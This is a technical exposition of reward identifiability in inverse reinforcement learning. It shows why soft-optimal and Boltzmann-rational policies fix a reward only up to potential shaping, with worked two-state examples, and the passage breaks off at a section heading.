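# Reward identifiability under Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behavior models

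## Rewards, demonstrators and identifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem arises when people can demonstrate a task, such as flying a helicopter, more easily than they can write down a reward for it. It also arises when people want to know the reward itself, as when an economist studies what workers value in a job.

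Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question of whether rewards can be identified from behavior to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the cost function behind them, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utility functions from observed choices. They also explain that any reward that reproduces an agent's behavior is enough to imitate it in the same environment, but predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment generally requires its actual reward.

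### The decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent following $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward. The action value, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

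$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of $a$, which measures how good the action is relative to the value of its state. The values under an optimal policy, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$.

As a small example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, stay and switch. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it stays in state 2 and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1/2$. Staying in state 2 forever is worth $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$, so $V^*(2) = 2$. From state 1 the best action is to switch, which gives no immediate reward but leads to state 2, so $V^*(1) = \gamma V^*(2) = 1$. The action values are $Q^*(1,\text{stay}) = 0.5$, $Q^*(1,\text{switch}) = 1$, $Q^*(2,\text{stay}) = 2$ and $Q^*(2,\text{switch}) = 0.5$.

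### Why optimal behavior says so little

Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem in its modern form in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as determining the reward that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large.

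The set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal always contains the zero reward, because every policy is optimal under it, as Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The same is true of any constant reward. Excluding constant rewards does not help much. Cao and colleagues describe rewards that give the agent a positive amount for taking the observed optimal action in each state and zero for any other action. If the amount is the same in every state, such a reward always fits the observed policy, whatever the amount.

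In the two-state example, an optimal agent switches out of state 1 and then stays in state 2. It would do the same if staying in state 2 earned 1,000 or one thousandth. The behavior shows which action is better but not how much better. Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. This lets an algorithm select a reward, but the preference comes from the observer, and the demonstrations do not support that reward over the others that fit.

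### Three rules for turning a reward into behavior

An observer can do better by making a more specific assumption about the demonstrator, the agent whose behavior is observed. The assumed rule that maps a reward to a policy is called the behavior model, and the literature mostly uses three.

The optimal demonstrator takes only actions that maximize $Q^*(s,a)$. When two actions tie, it may mix them in any proportion.

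The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q^*(s,b)/\lambda)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda > 0$ sets how random the actions are. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this form as a likelihood, to use each observed action to update a prior over rewards by Bayes' rule. This requires a probability for every action, including mistakes. They chose an exponential in $Q^*$ because it makes higher-valued actions more likely and is easy to work with. Their parameter, equal to $1/\lambda$, represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions.

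The soft-optimal demonstrator comes from a different line of thought. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, asked how to predict behavior while assuming as little as possible beyond some observed averages. The standard answer in statistics is to pick the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, among those that match the averages. An agent in a random environment, however, does not know future states when it acts. They therefore maximized causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what has happened so far. Their version has a finite horizon and no discounting. In the discounted version now in common use, the demonstrator maximizes

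$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

Solving this takes one step of calculus. Suppose the agent is in a state where action $a$ leads to a total future payoff $Q(s,a)$, and it must choose probabilities $q_a$ that maximize $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) + \lambda H(q)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives $q_a$ proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Putting that back into the objective gives the best achievable payoff, $\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Applied at every state, this yields the soft Bellman equations:

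$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda),$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

Here $V$ is the soft value, which counts future entropy as well as future reward. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum that lies between the largest $Q(s,a)$ and that value plus $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Ziebart and colleagues observe that replacing the smoothed maximum in their own recursion with a true maximum gives ordinary value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the soft equations have exactly one bounded solution. Each pass through the equations multiplies the distance between any two candidate Q-functions by at most $\gamma$, so repeated passes converge to that solution from any starting point.

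Economists derived the same equations without using entropy. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the observer sees exactly the soft-optimal choice probabilities. Kang proves the equivalence and concludes that an observer cannot distinguish the two models from records of states and actions. The entropy term therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent prefers to be unpredictable.

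### Planning for one's own randomness

The last two rules put different action values through the same exponential formula. A Boltzmann-rational agent uses $Q^*$, the value of an action if the agent behaves optimally from the next step on. It therefore plans as though its present choice were its last noisy one, even though its later choices are noisy too. A soft-optimal agent uses values that account for the randomness of its later choices.

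Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the soft-optimal attitude with a train journey. One route is direct, and the other has several changes but is slightly faster if the traveler misses no connection. A traveler who never makes mistakes takes the faster route, but one who knows that they sometimes do has reason to take the direct one.

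The same effect appears in the two-state example, where the soft Bellman equations with $\lambda = 1$ give $V(1) \approx 1.765$ and $V(2) \approx 2.462$.

| Demonstrator | Chance of switching in state 1 | Chance of staying in state 2 | Value of state 2 minus value of state 1, as used in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.622 | 0.818 | 1 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.586 | 0.794 | 0.697 |

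The Boltzmann-rational agent values state 2 at 2, as if it would stay there forever, but it leaves on about 18 percent of its visits, so its true expected reward from state 2 is only about 1.47. The soft-optimal agent accounts for leaving. It also gets more entropy in state 1, where its choice is closer to even. Both effects make state 2 less attractive relative to state 1. If $\gamma$ were zero, future rewards would not count and the two rules would coincide.

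Randomness also lets an observer rule out the zero reward. Under either random rule, an agent that earns nothing for any action chooses uniformly among its actions, which is inconsistent with a long record of an agent reliably switching 62 percent of the time.

### Identifiability and estimation

When the dynamics, discount factor and behavior model (including its temperature) are fixed, each reward determines a policy. Identifiability is a property of this map from rewards to policies. If two rewards determine the same policy, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, because demonstrations are only samples from that policy.

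*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes identifiability precise by grouping rewards that produce the same policy. The reward is identifiable up to a class of transformations when every transformation in the class preserves the policy and any two rewards with the same policy differ by a transformation in the class. The first condition shows that the ambiguity is at least as large as the class, and the second, which is usually harder to prove, shows that it is no larger.

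Each reward has exactly one Boltzmann-rational policy and one soft-optimal policy, so the map from rewards to policies is well defined for these random demonstrators. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that although entropy gives each reward a unique policy, different rewards can still produce the same policy. For optimal demonstrators, tied actions allow a reward to have several optimal policies, so the map needs a convention for choosing one. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator gives every optimal action positive probability, so the observer at least learns which actions tie.

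Estimation is the separate problem of learning the policy from a finite record. Cao and colleagues estimate $\pi(a|s)$ as the fraction of visits to state $s$ on which the agent took action $a$. This estimate converges to $\pi(a|s)$ if the agent keeps returning to $s$. In the example, 100 observed visits to state 1 give the switching probability with a standard error of about 0.05, and more visits reduce that error. Identifiability concerns the ambiguity about the reward that remains when the error has gone to zero.

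Many applications do not require exact recovery of the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, only requires a reward that induces approximately the same best responses between players. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards the observer cannot tell apart lead to the same decision.

Amin and Singh also distinguish between experimental and representational ambiguity. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has watched the agent in only one environment, and observing it in others could remove it. Representational ambiguity comes from using numbers to express rewards. For an optimal agent whose reward depends on the state, they treat the four-state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same, since subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number turns one into the other.

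### Potential shaping

The most important source of ambiguity started out as an engineering trick. Designers of learning agents often add extra rewards to encourage progress toward a goal, at the risk that the agent will chase the extras and forget the goal. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of supplement that carries no such risk. Take any function $w$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

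$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,w(s').$$

Many papers write the same thing with the opposite sign for $w$.

To see why this is safe, follow the added terms along any sequence of states, using the actual next state in place of its expectation. Over $T$ steps they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(w(s_t)-\gamma\,w(s_{t+1})\big) = w(s_0) - \gamma^T w(s_T).$$

Each intermediate $w(s_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last term vanishes as $T$ grows because $\gamma < 1$, which leaves a total supplement of $w(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping adds the same $w(s)$ to the value of every policy from state $s$. It also adds $w(s)$ to every action value in $s$, so advantages do not change.

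This change does not affect the behavior of any of the three demonstrators. The best action in each state stays the same. In the Boltzmann-rational formula, the numerator and denominator both gain a factor of $\exp(w(s)/\lambda)$, which cancels. The soft-optimal agent's objective changes by the same amount for every policy and its entropy term is unchanged, so the same policy remains optimal.

In the two-state example, let $w(1) = 0$ and $w(2) = -2$. The new reward is 0 for staying in either state, 1 for switching from state 1 to state 2, and $-2$ for switching back. Under the original reward, the agent likes being in state 2, whereas the new one rewards it for arriving there and penalizes it for leaving. A person reading the two rewards would describe different motives, but both produce all the same probabilities in the table above.

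If episodes end, the leftover term $\gamma^T w(s_T)$ no longer vanishes, and it depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires the potential to be zero at every terminal state.

### Successor redistribution

In some papers the reward also depends on the next state, written $r(s,a,s')$, which adds a second source of ambiguity. The agent picks its action before it knows the next state, so only the average of $r(s,a,s')$ over next states affects its plans. Successor redistribution is any change to $r(s,a,s')$ that keeps this average the same for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues, who defined it as $S'$-redistribution, note that it also permits arbitrary changes to the reward of transitions that never happen.

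Suppose that switching out of state 1 worked only half the time. A bonus of 1 for each success and a penalty of 1 for each failure would then cancel on average, and none of the three kinds of demonstrator would behave differently. But if switching always worked, the agent would collect the bonus every time. Skalse and Abate keep the next state in their rewards because a reward averaged over next states can be wrong once the transition probabilities change. When the dynamics are fixed, averaging loses nothing, so $r(s,a)$ is enough and successor redistribution does not arise.

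### What the observer knows

In the standard analysis, the observer knows the states and actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, and which of the three rules the demonstrator follows. For the random rules, the observer also knows $\lambda$, because the reward's overall scale cannot be recovered without it. The demonstrator's policy does not change over time, and its path can reach every state. The last condition matters because behavior carries no information about states the agent never visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the theory to continuous states and actions, has to allow arbitrary changes to the reward in those states.

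An observer who knows all this and has unlimited data also knows the exact policy, so only the reward is unknown. Cao and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, this observer can determine $r(s,a)$ up to potential shaping.

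## Recovering a reward from a soft-optimal policy up to potential shaping

The proof begins with the soft-optimal choice rule, $\pi(a|s)=\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda)$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The observer knows the left side, and therefore knows the advantage of every action. The soft Bellman equation replaces $Q(s,a)$ by $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$, and rearranging gives

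$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right except the soft value $V$, so knowing $V$ at every state would be enough to compute the reward exactly. But $V$ depends on the unknown reward, so how precisely the observer can recover the reward depends on whether the policy narrows down $V$.

It doesn't. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value:

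$$r_v(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

### Why every choice of v works

The rearrangement above shows that any reward with soft-optimal policy $\pi$ and soft value $v$ must have this form. We still need to check that, for an arbitrary $v$, the formula gives a reward whose soft value is $v$.

Suppose that it is, and compute the action values: $Q(s,a) = r_v(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s') = \lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. The smoothed maximum of these is

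$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda) = \lambda\log\Big(e^{v(s)/\lambda}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equations for $r_v$. Those equations have only one bounded solution, by the contraction argument in Kang, so $v$ is the soft value. The choice rule then gives $\exp((Q(s,a)-v(s))/\lambda)=\pi(a|s)$, as required.

Cao and colleagues take a different route, which doesn't rely on the contraction result. Let $V$ be the true soft value of $r_v$ and let $g(s)=(V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be its scaled distance from $v$. Putting $r_v$ into the soft Bellman equations gives

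$$\exp(g(s)) = \sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

The right side is an average of exponentials whose exponents are at most $\gamma\max g$. At the state where $g$ is largest, this gives $\max g\le\gamma\max g$, so $\max g\le 0$ because $\gamma<1$. The same argument with the inequalities reversed, at the state where $g$ is smallest, gives $\min g\ge 0$, so $g$ is zero everywhere.

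Now take two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ that produce the same policy, with soft values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the $\log\pi$ terms and leaves

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a) = w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,w(s'), \qquad w = v_1-v_2.$$

Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by potential shaping, where the potential is the difference between their soft values. Since shaping never changes a soft-optimal policy, the reward can be recovered from the policy only up to potential shaping.

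Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The reward has $|S||A|$ entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $|S|$ numbers free, one value $v(s)$ for each state. Different choices of $v$ always give different rewards, because each reward has only one soft value function. For example, raising $v$ by a constant $c$ in every state adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every entry of the reward.

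### What the policy does fix

Some comparisons between rewards come out the same whatever $v$ is. Suppose two actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Both then have the same $v$ terms, which cancel in the difference:

$$r(s,a)-r(s,b) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}.$$

If a commuter picks coffee three times as often as tea, and the drink has no effect on the rest of the journey, then the reward for coffee is $\lambda\log 3$, or about $1.1\lambda$, higher than the reward for tea. Rewards are harder to recover when the two actions lead to different places, because a commuter who usually turns left may like the turn itself or what lies at the end of the road.

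Paths can be compared in a similar way when the dynamics are deterministic. Along a path of $T$ steps from $s$ to $s'$, the $v$ terms in the sum of discounted rewards telescope to $v(s)-\gamma^T v(s')$, just as the potential did in the shaping argument. Two paths with the same start, end and length therefore have identical $v$ terms, and the difference between their discounted rewards is $\lambda$ times the difference between their discounted sums of log-probabilities. The policy determines this difference, but not the difference between paths that end in different states, which also depends on the values of those states.

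### Two states, four rewards and two free numbers

The two-state environment with the actions stay and switch is an example. The transitions are still deterministic, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, but the states are now called A and B and the reward is unknown. The observer has watched a soft-optimal agent long enough to know its policy, which is to stay with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B.

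Since $\log 0.8\approx-0.22$ and $\log 0.2\approx-1.61$, the theorem gives

$$\begin{aligned}
r(A,\text{stay}) &= -0.22+0.5\,v(A), & r(A,\text{switch}) &= -1.61+v(A)-0.5\,v(B),\\
r(B,\text{stay}) &= -1.61+0.5\,v(B), & r(B,\text{switch}) &= -0.22+v(B)-0.5\,v(A).
\end{aligned}$$

There are four rewards, the policy supplies two independent numbers, and $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are free.

The easiest choice is $v=0$, which makes the rewards equal to the log-probabilities: $-0.22$ for staying in A, $-1.61$ for leaving it, $-1.61$ for staying in B and $-0.22$ for leaving it. Under this reward every state has a soft value of zero, so where an action leads doesn't affect the agent's choice. The reward $\lambda\log\pi$ therefore produces the observed policy at any discount factor and under any transitions, which is seldom what an observer wants from a reward.

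Several methods nevertheless arrive at $\log\pi(a|s)$ as the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods weight trajectories by the exponential of their total reward. They interpret this as assuming that $\pi(a|s)$ is proportional to $\exp(r(s,a))$, which corresponds to a constant value function $v$ and a demonstrator who ignores the future. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from a learning agent's and uses the classifier's score as a reward. Kang finds that this score equals $\log\pi(a|s)$ if the dynamics are deterministic and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Splitting the score into a reward and a potential takes further assumptions.

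Another common method looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of optimal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when the candidate rewards all have the form $\lambda\log\pi$, this is the same optimization problem as fitting a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, so the recovered reward contains no information beyond the fitted policy.

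### Fixing the reward of one action in each state

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, the "anchor action" in Kang's terminology. For example, in a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model's specification.

Write $a_0$ for the anchor action, which may differ from state to state, and $g(s)$ for its known reward. The theorem must hold for the anchor as it does for any other action:

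$$g(s) = \lambda\log\pi(a_0|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)\,v(s').$$

This is one linear equation for each state, with one unknown for each state. Let $P_{a_0}$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the next-state probabilities under the anchor action. The equations become $(I-\gamma P_{a_0})v=g-\lambda\log\pi(a_0|\cdot)$, so

$$v = (I-\gamma P_{a_0})^{-1}\big(g-\lambda\log\pi(a_0|\cdot)\big).$$

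The inverse of $I-\gamma P_{a_0}$ always exists. If $x=\gamma P_{a_0}x$ for some vector $x$, then the largest entry of $x$ in absolute value is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $x$ is zero. Once $v$ is known, the formula for $r_v$ gives the reward of every other action. The observer only has to solve linear equations, not the demonstrator's planning problem, because the smoothed maximum no longer appears.

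The term $-\lambda\log\pi(a_0|s)$ in the solution equals $V(s)-Q(s,a_0)$, which is how much more value the agent gets from choosing freely in $s$ than from being forced to take the anchor action. Expanding the inverse as $I+\gamma P_{a_0}+\gamma^2P_{a_0}^2+\dots$ shows that $v(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of $g$ and this difference for an agent that starts in $s$ and takes the anchor action at every step.

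In the example, let staying be the anchor and set its reward to zero in both states. An agent that always stays in A collects 0.22 per step, which comes to $0.22/(1-0.5)\approx0.45$. In B it collects 1.61 per step, for a total of 3.22. So $v=(0.45,\,3.22)$, and the remaining rewards are

$$r(A,\text{switch}) = -1.61+0.45-1.61 = -2.77, \qquad r(B,\text{switch}) = -0.22+3.22-0.22 = 2.77.$$

Under this reward, the agent receives −2.77 for leaving A and +2.77 for leaving B. B is now the more valuable state, although the agent spends most of its time in A. It stays in A to delay the penalty for leaving, and B has a high value because an agent there will soon receive the reward for leaving.

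Economists proved an earlier version of this result. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that if the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved shocks, and the current and future payoffs of a reference action are fixed, only one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the observed choices.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. This is right for behavior in the observed environment: every policy with positive probabilities has an anchored reward that explains it, so no demonstration can contradict the choice of $g$. But the recovered reward depends on that choice. If $g$ is off by the same constant in every state, all the recovered rewards simply shift by that constant. If the error varies by state, it can change the rewards for other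 actions by different amounts. Suppose staying in A is really worth 1, rather than the assumed 0, while staying in B is worth 0 as assumed. Then the correct $v(A)$ is higher by 2, as is the correct reward for leaving A, and the correct reward for leaving B is lower by 1.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* selects a reward by least squares, so it does not need a known action. It weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits that state and takes that action in the long run. In the example, the agent spends 80 percent of its time in A, and the reward with the smallest weighted mean square comes from $v=(1.11,\,0.56)$. This reward is a convenient target for estimation because it is unique and an analyst can measure errors against it. The paper states that the least-squares criterion selects a representative reward without removing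 the ambiguity.

| How the observer chooses $v$ | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B | Chance of staying in A if $\gamma$ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v=0$ | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| Least squares | 0.33 | −0.78 | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.75 |

All three rewards in the table produce the observed policy, as does a reward that ignores the action and is 2.77 higher in A than in B. These rewards also give the same difference in total discounted reward between any two paths of equal length that start and end in the same states. For example, starting in A, staying twice earns 1.39 more than leaving and coming back under each of them. The last column shows that the rewards in the table predict different behavior for an agent that stops caring about the future and chooses by immediate reward alone. An observer who picked one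 of them for convenience and used it to forecast behavior at a new discount factor could therefore be far off.

### An experiment with perfect information

Cao and colleagues tested this with a numerical search for the reward. They generated a random reward and random transition probabilities for an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, set $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$, and computed the soft-optimal policy. They gave the search program the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. The program used gradient descent to adjust a candidate reward and value function together, reducing the squared difference between the true action probabilities and those implied by the candidates. They ran it for 2,000 steps from each of six random starting points, drawn from the same distribution as the true reward.

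The error in fitting the policy fell quickly toward zero, and the recovered action probabilities differed from the true ones by on the order of 0.0001. The recovered rewards and values were still wrong.

This happens because the reward has 50 entries and the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, so the rewards that fit perfectly form a ten-dimensional flat set. Gradient descent stops when it reaches that set, at a point that depends on where it started. A low error therefore does not show that the reward is correct. When Cao and colleagues also supplied the policy that the same reward produces at a discount factor of 0.25, the search recovered the reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with errors roughly a tenth as large as before.

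### States the demonstrator never visits

The theorem assumes that the whole policy is known, but demonstrations reveal it only in states that the agent reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyzes the consequences in a setting with a fixed number of steps $T$ and no discounting. Rewards may change from step to step, so the potential may too. A shaping term at step $t$ has the form $\psi_t(s)-\mathbb{E}[\psi_{t+1}(s')]$, with $\psi_{T+1}=0$.

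The paper proves that adding $h$ to the reward leaves the distribution of the demonstrator's trajectories unchanged exactly when $h$ is the sum of a shaping term and a function that is zero on every state-action pair the demonstrator visits (with probability one, if states are continuous). The "only if" direction follows from applying the logarithm step at the start of this derivation to the visited pairs. The "if" direction holds because shaping preserves the policy and the second function never contributes to the total reward. If the observer also knew the policy in unvisited states, only the shaping term would remain.

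A soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so the states it never visits are states it cannot reach, whatever its reward. If the switch action were broken in the two-state example and the agent started in A, the rewards in B could be anything. The rewards in A would be better identified than before, because both actions would lead back to A. If the agent chose to stay 80 percent of the time, the reward for staying would have to exceed the reward for switching by $\log 4\approx1.39$.

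The same theorem gives a test for whether a change of reward $h$ can be detected from behavior. The test computes the advantages of $h$ under the demonstrator's policy, treating $h$ as the entire reward and leaving out entropy. The change cannot be detected exactly when these advantages are zero at every visited state-action pair, meaning that $h$ makes none of these actions better or worse than the policy's average in that state.

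### Continuous states and actions

The derivation depends little on having finitely many states. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves the formula for general state spaces with finitely many actions, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows continuous actions, with probability densities in place of probabilities. The free part of the reward is again one number for each state, so with a continuum of states it is an unknown function rather than a finite list of numbers.

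Assuming a simple form for the reward makes the number of free parameters finite again. Cao and colleagues work through an example similar to Kalman's original question. The state and action are real numbers, the next state is linear in both plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic in both. The soft-optimal agent draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state. The reward has six coefficients, but the policy determines only three numbers: the slope and intercept of the mean, and the variance. The other three degrees of freedom are the coefficients of the soft value, which is quadratic in the state.

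Assuming the reward is quadratic reduces an infinite-dimensional ambiguity to three numbers, one of which only shifts the reward by a constant. The ambiguity that remains comes from quadratic potentials, which the assumption doesn't rule out.

### Demonstrators with habits

The entropy term treats all actions alike: an agent with no reward at stake picks uniformly. Real demonstrators may have defaults. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that pay a cost for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$, in proportion to $\lambda\log(\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s))$. The recovery formula becomes

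$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

A uniform default gives the earlier formula up to a constant, while any other default gives a different set of rewards. Suppose the agent in the example stays in A 80 percent of the time and in B 20 percent of the time by default. With $v=0$, the formula now gives zero reward everywhere, so an agent with no goals would behave exactly as observed. The agent's randomness therefore rules out the zero reward only if the observer knows the agent's default.

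Adamczyk and colleagues show that replacing the default policy $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$ and adding $\lambda\log(\pi_0(a|s)/\pi_1(a|s))$ to the reward leaves the soft-optimal policy and the soft state values unchanged. More data from the same environment therefore can't separate the effect of the default policy from that of the reward, and the shaping theorem holds only after the observer has fixed the default.

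Their work also gives another explanation of why shaping is the only freedom. When a reward changes from $r$ to $\tilde r$, the change in the soft action values solves a second soft decision problem, with reward $\tilde r-r$ and the old policy as its default. The new policy matches the old one exactly when the default is optimal in this second problem. That requires the change in action value to be the same for all actions in a state, say $w(s)$. By the Bellman equation for the second problem, the expected change in reward is then $w(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$.

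Adamczyk and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, and they claim that every change that preserves the policy must have the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which is shaping with the opposite sign. This is correct for the reward averaged over next states, but it is too strong if read literally, because successor redistribution also preserves the policy.

### A follower in a game

A related ambiguity appears when the environment includes another player. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* considers a leader who commits to a random mix $\mu$ over actions $a$, and a follower who sees the mix and then picks an action $b$. The follower maximizes expected reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy. The game lasts one round, so there are no future values, and the follower's choice probabilities are

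$$\nu_\mu(b) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_a\mu(a)\,r(a,b)\Big).$$

An observer who knows these probabilities can recover the average reward $\sum_a\mu(a)r(a,b)$ of each action $b$, up to one constant. The observer cannot recover the individual entries $r(a,b)$ from these averages.

Suppose each player has two actions, the leader plays each of its actions half the time, and $\lambda=1$. A follower whose reward is always zero will choose each action half the time. A follower whose first action is worth 1 more than its second against the leader's first action, and 1 less against the leader's second, will do the same. If the leader commits to its first action, the zero-reward follower still splits its choices evenly, but the other takes its first action 73 percent of the time, so a leader who confused the two could plan badly.

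Knowing the reward's structure can help identify it. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the logarithms of the choice ratios give $|B|-1$ linear equations for the $d$ weights, where $|B|$ is the number of follower actions. The weights are unique if and only if these equations have rank $d$, which is impossible when the follower has $d$ actions or fewer. The paper also proves that the remaining ambiguity can hurt the leader. For any fixed temperature, there is a game in which no method using responses to a single leader policy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss falls below a certain positive amount. This holds for every such policy and any number of observations.

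The leader can remedy this by committing to each of its actions in turn and observing the follower's responses, which determine $r(a,b)$ up to a separate constant for each $a$. These constants do not affect the leader's planning, because the follower does not control $a$ and a bonus that depends only on $a$ never changes its choice. The paper covers one-round games and leaves games with changing states as an open problem.

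## How much ambiguity remains under optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators

The shaping theorem covers soft-optimal demonstrators. Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to all three behavior models, including the Boltzmann-rational model, which earlier identifiability work had left out. Skalse and Abate later restated these results and added others on the problems the remaining ambiguity causes.

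Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies leave exactly the same ambiguity, because each determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. An optimal policy determines much less about the reward, even if the demonstrator uses every optimal action. The observer learns which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the other actions are.

### Inverting a Boltzmann-rational policy

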